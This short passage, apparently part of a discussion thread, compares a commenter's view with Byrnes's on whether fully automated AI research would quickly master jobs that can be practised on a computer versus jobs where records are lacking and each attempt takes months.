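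If AI research is fully automated, the commenter's view is more likely to be right for jobs that a model can practise on a computer, because AI could also do the collecting and simulating, quickly and in parallel. Byrnes's point is stronger for jobs where the records don't exist and each attempt takes months.
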